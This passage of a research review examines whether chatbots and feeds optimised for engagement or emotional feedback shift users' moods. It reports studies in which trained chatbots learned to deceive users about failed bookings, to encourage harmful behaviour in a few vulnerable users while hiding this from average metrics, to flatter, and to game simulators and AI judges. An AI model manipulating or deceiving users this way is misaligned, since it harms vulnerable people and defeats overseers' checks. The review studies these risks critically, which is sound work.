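Companies do something similar when they use A/B tests to decide which version of a chatbot to release. If one version happens to make its users lonelier, and lonely users write more, that version wins the comparison without having to plan any of this. Even a test of one day's use would favour it if its users had already been talking to that version for some time. No experiment has shown this happening to people's moods, but it requires only ordinary product testing and an effect on users that differs between versions.

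Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing a topic prominently always increases users' interest in it, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Users' interests therefore drift under any recommender. With selection among 20 recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, and interests changed faster and further. At the same accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users.

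After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left, which complicates the claim about cause. If a chatbot's users become sadder on average, the chatbot might be making people sad, or the cheerful users might be leaving. An engagement score could rise in either case.

### Simulated users who can be won over

Most chatbot training is short-sighted, because it scores one reply or a few turns at a time. It can still change a chatbot's tone a great deal. The usual objective is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the ideal solution has a simple form:

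new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot gives sombre replies 20% of the time and neutral ones 80% of the time. If sombre replies score 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, about 65% of its replies will be sombre after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this objective to analyse how training shifts a model towards endorsing users' false beliefs.

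Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training can go. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, training moved the chatbot towards the replies that had earned a thumbs up, and the updated chatbot produced the next batch. The conversations came from about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

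- Therapy: the user describes a temptation, such as drug use or theft.
- Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Politics: the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

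In the therapy and politics conversations, the chatbot exploited what its users already wanted, so it didn't need to change them. The advice conversations come closer to user tampering. If the chatbot plays down the risks, the simulated user is more likely to try the harmful thing, enjoy it, and rate the later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, since smoking a cigarette doesn't usually lead people to rate a chatbot more highly two messages later.

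Their most important result comes from a set of therapy experiments in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

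A companion chatbot could therefore learn to give sombre replies to people who write to it on bad evenings, even if nearly everyone else rewarded cheerfulness. This would be hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse than the original. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so reading that reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

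No real person gave feedback in these experiments, and the trained conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, but this training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour. Slower influence, in which a chatbot changes a user's mood over weeks and benefits from the change later, remains untested. Adding safety data and filtering out bad conversations helped only partly.

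Later work has turned the distinction between users into a standard test. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the training reward for a reply to a trusting user depends only on how much it agrees with them. For sceptical users, the reward is an average of five other criteria, reduced if the reply is too agreeable. A separate "true" score applies those criteria to everyone, so a system that flatters trusting users earns a high training reward but a low true score.

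### Emotion scores as a reward

A thumbs up is at best an indirect sign of how someone feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, made the feeling itself the reward, or at least a simulated version of it. Their training works as follows:

1. A language model plays a user with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
2. The chatbot replies, and the simulator reasons about how this user would feel on reading the reply. It then updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
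3. The simulator writes the user's next message to fit the new score.
4. The conversation ends when the user reaches the emotional goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns.
5. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

A conversation that ends with the user's emotion score at 80 earns a reward of 0.8, whether the user started at 20 or 70. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from reasoning steps that a researcher can read. The word doesn't mean that anyone checked the score against a person's feelings during training.

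Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user's score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. After training, the chatbot used more praise and more than eight times as much deep empathy, such as recognising what a user hadn't said directly, but it still rarely gave advice.

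Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. But by default the same simulator was used for both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned to score well with that particular simulator. With a more reserved and demanding simulator, the best version scored 59.6. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the trained model on an outside test of emotional intelligence, which another AI model marks out of 100. It scored 61.8, against 60.1 for the original model. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, but a rise of 66 points with the simulator and less than 2 on the outside test suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the simulator.

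Chatbots can also learn to exploit the weaknesses of AI judges during training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), chatbots trained against a small judge model learned to write very long replies full of repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was not used in the training. People might find such replies comforting for a while, or just tiresome.

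Even an accurate emotion score wouldn't measure what happens after the conversation. Someone could finish with a score of 90 because the chatbot helped them see a problem differently, or because it told them they were right to cut off their friends. RLVER also instructs the chatbot to either improve the user's mood or build a closer relationship with them, and these goals can conflict when the user is lonely.

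The effect also depends on whether the reward is based on the user's final score or on how much the score rises during the conversation. RLVER uses the final score, so a user who has recovered and arrives in good spirits brings at least as much reward as one who arrives in despair. If the reward were based on the rise, someone who arrived at 30 every evening and left at 70 would give the chatbot 40 points a day, while someone who had recovered, arriving at 70 and leaving at 75, would give it 5. The drop between conversations would not be subtracted. A system that planned across many evenings would then get more reward from users who never recovered, even though every conversation made them feel better.

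*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative score that avoids this problem within a single turn. The system, which helps people with tasks such as bookings, drafts several replies to the same message, and a simulated user's reaction to each is scored +1, 0 or −1. Each draft's reward is its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. If four drafts score +1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because all the drafts answer the same message, the system gains nothing from the user having started out unhappy. A second reward covers success at the task over the whole conversation, and the combination improved both task success and users' ratings of the experience.

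Since then, most work has added more parts to the reward. *Echo-N1* (2025), a companion model, combines a reward for empathy with one for a captivating, human-like style. The style reward could well increase attachment, which neither reward measures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues score how well the chatbot understood the user, how well its reply expressed that understanding, and how the user would probably receive it. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces the total sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average. They also penalize flattery and repetition. Their model scored 66.6 on the outside test, and in a blinded study about 70% of human participants preferred its replies.

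*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds planning. After each reply, the model predicts how the user's needs and emotions will change, sometimes several steps ahead. A judge scores whether the predicted change is plausible, and another reward covers the predicted course of the user's emotions over the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues prove that looking further ahead reduces the error from short-sightedness, but they keep the look-ahead short because prediction errors accumulate. With simulated users, 92.1% of conversations about everyday emotional situations succeeded, compared with 91.1% for RLVER's method and 88.7% for the untrained model. Planning a few steps ahead within one conversation is far from planning over months, but this is the type of learner that exploited its users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

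### Warmth without a reward

A chatbot's response to emotion can also change when no user, real or simulated, rewards the change. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

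The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every kind of question, and their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

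Training on any set of rewritten conversations might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies. The change in error rates after cold training ranged from a 13-point decrease to a 3-point increase. A general loss of ability in the warm models is also unlikely because, with one exception, they did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar effect to warm training, but a weaker and less consistent one.

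Nobody intended these models to treat sad people differently. They most likely learned warmth from human writing, in which people often soften the truth for someone who is struggling. A company could therefore produce a chatbot that agrees more with sad users without collecting any feedback from them. However, the experiment used scripted messages and did not measure how a sad person feels after getting such an answer.

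### Training on real users' reactions

Three companies have published results from live products. The earliest is Chai Research, which used a scoring model to choose among its chatbot's drafts. Its headline figures, 70% for conversation length and 30% for retention, don't describe the same version of the system. The detailed results reach 54% for conversation length, and part of that came from using a better chatbot. The rise in retention comes from a 30-day test in which Irvine and colleagues compared three scoring models with the plain chatbot:

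| What the scoring model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scoring model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. "Engagement" therefore includes at least two behaviours that training can change separately, and they may go with different moods. Someone might talk for hours on a desperate night and never return, while someone else visits briefly every day because the chatbot is fun. Irvine and colleagues assigned users to versions at random, so the scoring models did cause the changes in behaviour, but the study didn't measure how anyone felt.

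In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They first trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in whether this prediction had zero, moderate or high weight in the reward. Helpfulness and safety had their own rewards. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the moderate-weight version received 9.7% more hearts than the zero-weight version, and the high-weight version received 28% more than the zero-weight version.

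Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The predicted helpfulness of the replies fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the high-weight one. The assistant also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the high-weight version, which sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

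So Chai's scoring model favoured replies that kept people talking, and Meta's favoured replies that ended the conversation, even though each model's signal came from users who liked what they read. In one of Meta's examples, a user says that their day is going badly. The ordinary reply and the high-scoring reply both express sympathy, but the ordinary one ends by asking what is wrong, while the high-scoring one ends with encouragement and a list of resources. It is hard to guess which reply would leave the person feeling better the next day. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) adopts Meta's approach but predicts several user behaviours over different time spans, which makes tricks like the farewells easier to detect.

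Meta's three versions isolate the effect of a single reward, but the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with changes to memory and training data. The update shows more about how such a model gets released. According to OpenAI, its automated tests mostly looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No check before release measured sycophancy, and the research under way at OpenAI on mirroring and emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the process. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

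The episode is the closest real case to the selection loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests, because users' reactions influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. It doesn't show that the model made anyone's mood worse for long. OpenAI described the model's behaviour, including "validating doubts" and "urging impulsive actions", but did not publish measurements of users' emotions. Randomised experiments are better suited to measuring how sycophantic replies affect people.

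According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that pleases people at first but soon annoys them. But it also moves training towards rewarding slow changes in users, including dependence, since a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

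## Feeds and recommendations: audits and field experiments

Companies ranked social media feeds by engagement long before they trained chatbots for it, so researchers have had more time to test feeds on real users. Unlike a chatbot, which writes its own text, a feed can affect mood only through which of other people's posts it shows and in what order.

### Hiding friends' good and bad news

In 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 randomly selected users for one week. It held back posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own status updates.

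*Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones than a control group. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Segelken and Shackford (2014), who announced the result for Cornell University, described it as emotions spreading among users. The result counts against the idea that friends' good news makes people miserable by comparison, because seeing less of it should then have cheered them up.

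The effects were tiny. According to a critique on The Society Pages, a sociology website, all of them were below 0.1%, or less than one word in every thousand that a person wrote, and a sample this large makes even trivial differences likely to be statistically significant. The researchers argued that, across all of Facebook, even an effect this small would alter hundreds of thousands of updates a day. Both points can be true, and such a small average could also hide a few people who reacted strongly.

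A more basic objection is that posted words are a poor measure of feeling. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may hold back a joke out of tact without feeling any worse. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain instead of an experiment and found a much larger spread. Rain changed the emotional tone of Facebook users' posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, the posts of one to two others also changed. Friends' moods can't cause rain, so this is good evidence that tone spreads, but this study too measured the tone of posts rather than how anyone felt.

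Most of the outcry over the Facebook experiment was about consent. Users had agreed only to the site's standard terms, and no outside body had carried out a meaningful ethics review. The journal later added a statement of concern to the paper. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited such ethical worries when they chose to study contagion on Twitter by observation alone. Observation makes it hard to rule out common causes, such as a football result that cheers up both a user and everyone the user follows. Several later studies instead rely on volunteers who install a browser extension that records or rearranges their feed without the company's help.

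The Facebook experiment gives weak evidence that a feed can influence its users' emotions. It gives no evidence about which direction a feed that adapts to emotion would move them, because the researchers decided in advance which posts to hide, regardless of how a user felt.

### What engagement ranking adds

Twitter's ordinary ranking did respond to users: in April 2023, it predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and lingering for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined which tweets this kind of ranking selects. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all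 the tweets in random order and rated how the author of each tweet seemed to feel and how the tweet made them feel.

| Average rating, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely) | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger in the tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Readers' anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Readers' anxiety | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
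| Readers' sadness | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Readers' happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.12 |

Measured in standard deviations, readers' anger rose more than twice as much as their happiness. Measured in points on the scale, both rose by about 0.1, because happiness varied more from reader to reader. Readers also stayed far happier than they were angry. So the ranking made Twitter more emotional in general, and anger stood out because there was so little of it in the chronological feed. For political tweets, however, readers' anger rose by 0.38 standard deviations and their other feelings did not change significantly.

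Readers felt both happier and angrier with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since companies use A/B tests to find the ranking that brings people back. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. A company that chooses a ranking by time spent can therefore end up with a feed that makes people a little angrier, though nobody has shown that the anger is why they stay.

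The survey also measured stated preferences, as opposed to those suggested by clicks, by asking people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, the engagement feed scored slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, and readers' own feelings differed in the same way. It also had fewer tweets from the other political side, but hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

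Part of this emotional improvement was almost inevitable, because the same people rated how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, and few people ask for more of what upsets them. The ratings also cover only reactions to single tweets, so they can't show how either feed would affect someone's mood over a month.

### Learning from angry replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, point to replies as a reason a ranking system might favour anger that users don't ask for. In September and October 2024, they collected two feeds from each of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter): the "Following" feed of accounts the user had chosen and the algorithm's "For You" feed. The users also filled in a standard survey of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, *How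 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*). Posts from accounts that people followed mostly matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values.

The researchers explain the likely mechanism in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*. People mostly respond to posts by liking them. They reply less, often to posts that clash with their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from a reply than from a like. Suppose someone likes 93 posts and replies to 7, and a reply counts twenty times as much as a like (a made-up weight). Replies then supply 60% of what the algorithm learns about this person, and they will see a lot of posts they want to argue with.

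A friendly like and a furious reply both count as engagement, and the weight given to each determines which one the feed is optimized to produce. The feed then shows more of the content that provokes the reactions it scores highly. This is the closest any feed study comes to supporting the claim that these systems push users' emotions in a particular direction.

Still, Epstein and colleagues observed the feeds without changing them, and they measured clashing values, not anger. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In their article, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media, saying X might simply carry more right-wing content. If so, part of the mismatch would come from the supply of posts and not from users' reactions.

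Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 that angry replies had been leading the algorithm to show people more rage bait (posts designed to provoke anger). He said that the company had since given posts by friends a 15-fold boost in the part of the system that predicts replies, and that this had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, a large part of the problem came from one setting that a company can change in a single update, and the 2024 data describe a feed that has since changed.

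### Turning hostility down and up

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested how hostile political posts affect the people who see them. A browser extension rearranged the X feeds of American volunteers in the summer before the 2024 election, and 1,256 people completed the study. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

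For the first three days, the extension left the feeds alone. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, and each group had its own control group. Small surveys in the feed asked people how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, or how warmly they felt towards the other party. These are the differences from the control groups, in points out of 100:

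| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Calm and excitement did not change in either group. The results for anger and sadness are clear evidence of influence, because participants were randomly assigned, used their own feeds and were asked directly about their emotions. All three are improvements on counting words in status updates.

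The two changes moved anger by the same amount, although the first removed 91% of people's exposure to hostile posts and the second added only 23%. This is probably because the extension placed each survey just after a spot where it had removed or inserted a hostile post. The answers therefore largely compare people who had just scrolled past such a post with people who hadn't. Five points may be roughly the immediate effect of one hostile post on a reader's anger, so it is a poor guide to their mood over the whole day.

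The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. ScienceBlog reports the same pattern from the version later published in *Science*. But the survey could easily have missed a small difference, because it asked people to remember how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media during the past week, with five options from "never" to "all the time". The change in feelings about the other party did last until the survey, and the abstract of the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gives it as two points.

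Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, which is harder to reconcile with the claim of direction. People visited X about as often, spent about as long there and liked about as many posts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which suggests that ranking by engagement would do little to favor them. But these estimates are imprecise. The share of posts that people reshared was 0.52% in the control group and 1.07% in the group that saw more hostile posts, and even this difference was not significant. Political posts as a whole did get more engagement than other posts, and a third of them were hostile. A feed that promotes political posts because they get more engagement will therefore also promote hostile ones, even if hostility itself does not increase engagement.

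### Low mood and negative pages

In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested whether low mood leads people to negative web pages and whether those pages then lower their mood further. This is closer than anger at a politician to the low mood of a person who writes to a chatbot on bad evenings. They ran four studies, the last in two parts, with 1,145 people in total.

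In the first study, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and shared their browsing history. In the second, 447 people did so for a single half-hour. Software scored each page by its share of strongly negative words, such as "despise" and "danger". People who visited pages with a larger share of these words had slightly more symptoms of poor mental health, such as anxiety, depression and compulsive behaviour. The correlations were 0.13 and 0.14, so the negativity of the pages accounted for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms between people. Positive words had no consistent relationship with symptoms.

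Many participants also rated their mood just before and after browsing. Those in a worse mood beforehand then visited more negative pages, and those who visited more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even after adjusting for their earlier mood. Both links appeared in both studies, but the link between earlier mood and browsing only just reached statistical significance each time (p = 0.048 and 0.049).

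Multiplying the two links gives an estimate of the loop's strength. In the second study, a mood one standard deviation below average went with pages 0.097 standard deviations more negative, and pages one standard deviation more negative went with a mood 0.093 standard deviations lower. Each pass through the loop therefore adds about 0.9% of the original drop in mood. Kelly and Sharot note that people spend an average of 6.5 hours a day online, which is equivalent to thirteen half-hour sessions. If the effects accumulated across sessions, the loop would add about 12% a day. A low mood that would otherwise fade by a third in a day would still fade, but more slowly.

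This estimate is probably too low, because imprecise measures make real links look weaker and participants knew that researchers would see their browsing. The third study, with 102 people, was designed to test causation and found stronger effects. Participants first read two pages picked by Kelly and Sharot, either very negative or neutral. The negative pages clearly lowered mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose pages with about 30% more negative words (3.4% of all words, against 2.6%).

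The experiment showed both halves of the loop in sequence, but it had weaknesses. Kelly and Sharot did not actively randomise people to the two groups. They posted identical recruitment adverts for the two conditions within 35 minutes of each other, which probably came close to random assignment. They also excluded 37 of the 139 participants for supplying too little text. And the negative pages could have affected later browsing without changing mood. For example, someone who had just read about a disease might have looked up its symptoms.

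The last study tested whether labels could weaken the loop. Participants saw three real Google results for the same search and chose one to read. Some also saw a label on each result showing whether the page tends to make people feel better or worse. The 55 people who saw labels chose fewer negative pages than the 54 who didn't, though this difference too was only just significant. In the follow-up, 200 new participants all saw labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24%, and reported better moods after positive pages. But the follow-up had no unlabelled group, so it can't show that the labels themselves improved anyone's mood.

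Kelly and Sharot don't recommend emotional labels alone, because a frightening page about smoking and cancer could save a reader's life. But the labels did put people in a low mood off pages that would make them feel worse, which should not have happened if they had been picking negative pages in order to feel bad. At least some people seem to read such pages without expecting to feel worse.

None of the four studies manipulated a recommender. Participants chose their own pages, and the method could not capture most social media pages, which require a password. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms trained on past behaviour might strengthen the loop by showing gloomy people more gloomy content. They present this as speculation, though the models of recommenders make it plausible. The human half of the loop has some experimental support, but nobody has yet measured how much a recommender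 adds to it.

### A year of phone screens

Half an hour on Firefox also leaves out most of what people look at. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) followed 145 American adults who let an app take a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones, for up to a year. The 111 million screenshots covered everything from messages to games. An image model scored each one for valence and arousal, and participants filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks.

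When a person's screen showed more negative content than usual for them, their next depression score tended to be higher. The average link was weak, with a coefficient of −0.36 on a scale from 0 to 60. People who generally saw more negative content than others were not significantly more depressed, although with 145 people the study could have missed such a difference. Anxiety had no overall link with how negative the content was. For both depression and anxiety, the link was strongest when the negative content was also low in arousal, meaning more gloomy than enraging. Twitter's engagement ranking mainly added anger, so the negative content it added may not be the kind that would explain depression.

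The link between content and depression also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.74, almost five times the size of the average link. If the links follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about four in ten people reported more symptoms after more positive content. Some of them might watch comedies when they feel bad. A feed that showed everyone more cheerful posts might therefore help some users and do little for others.

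It is unclear whether the gloomy content caused low mood. The depression questionnaire covers the preceding week or two, which overlaps with the days when the app recorded people's screens, so a low mood could have come first and led to the gloomy content. The image model's valence scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings of the same screenshots, and the model may miss the meaning of text.

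### What remains when the feed changes

One trial on X suggests that a feed's effects can persist after the feed changes, though it found this for opinions and not moods. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* reports that researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

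Although this resembles bistability, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* has a simpler explanation. The algorithm led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so part of what persisted was the list of accounts they followed. The same could happen with mood. Someone who follows a dozen despairing accounts during a bad month will keep seeing their posts in a better one, however the company ranks them. They could seem stuck in a low mood when the posts are sustaining it, and unfollowing the accounts might be enough to end it.

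The same experiment on X had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. Milli and colleagues also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, in which ranking had no significant effect on people's feelings about the other party over periods of up to three months. These null results concern politics, but they give reason not to assume that reactions to single posts add up over time. A five-point rise in anger after a hostile post might accumulate when repeated many times a day, or it might fade each time before the next post.

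*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, with about 35,000 users, that removed the feed altogether. Some users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while a control group did so for only the first of those weeks. Compared with the control group, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement seemed to come mostly from people over 35 on Facebook and from women under 25 on Instagram, but this breakdown was exploratory.

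So these products probably lower mood a little on average. The trial can't show whether ranking is the cause, because people who deactivated also lost their friends' news, the arguments and the habit of checking, and they gained free time. The trial is mild evidence against settling, because leaving for six weeks would not have helped much if Facebook had pushed many people into a low state that sustained itself. The improvement fits the steady tone in the toy model better, though the average could hide a small group who stayed low.

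Almost none of this research tests settling directly. A direct test would have to follow people who keep using a feed through disturbances such as a good holiday or a bad week at work. The audits and browsing experiments recorded feelings within minutes of a post or page, which is too soon. The phone study had suitable data, with an average of 24 mood reports per person over a year, but the researchers examined whether screen content predicted the next report, not how quickly people recovered.

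## Randomised experiments with chatbots

Chatbots are easier to experiment with than feeds, because researchers can set up their own and control how it behaves. They can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, or to a chatbot and some other activity, and follow them for weeks. Most of these trials measure loneliness as well as mood, since a common worry is that chatbots replace friends. Some also measure attachment to the chatbot.

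### Different versions of ChatGPT

In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* lists four outcomes: loneliness, social interaction with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a system for emotional needs so much that its absence causes distress or it displaces other support.

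None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. With about 327 people per mode, the trial would usually have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It also had no group without a chatbot, so comparing the nine versions would not have revealed an increase in loneliness that they all caused equally.

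People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned. The researchers randomised the mode and the type of conversation but not the number of minutes, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the participants are lonely, score 60 on a loneliness scale and talk to the chatbot for 12 minutes a day because nobody else is around. The other half score 40 and talk to it for 6 minutes. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, each extra minute of daily use would go with 3.3 more points of loneliness.

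Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes only part of the problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and the initial survey can't show that. Heavy use may still be harmful, but to find out, researchers would have to randomise how much people use a chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants during that time.

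Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also met others in person more often. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

Ordinary use of AI probably makes people slightly lonelier, but its adaptation to emotion is unlikely to be the reason. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked it. A very good search engine that didn't respond to mood might have the same effect.

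The trial also gives a reason to doubt that heavy use explains the worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how much time people said they usually spent with AI each day. If time spent caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. However, people may misjudge their own use, and heavy use for company could have different effects from heavy use for work.

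Two weeks after the experiment, people in the two-week group were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. There are simpler explanations for this than a move to a new stable state. The group reported still using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. They may also have stayed in touch with the people they had started seeing, much as users of X kept following the accounts they had started to follow. And only 442 of the 625 participants answered the last survey.

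### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

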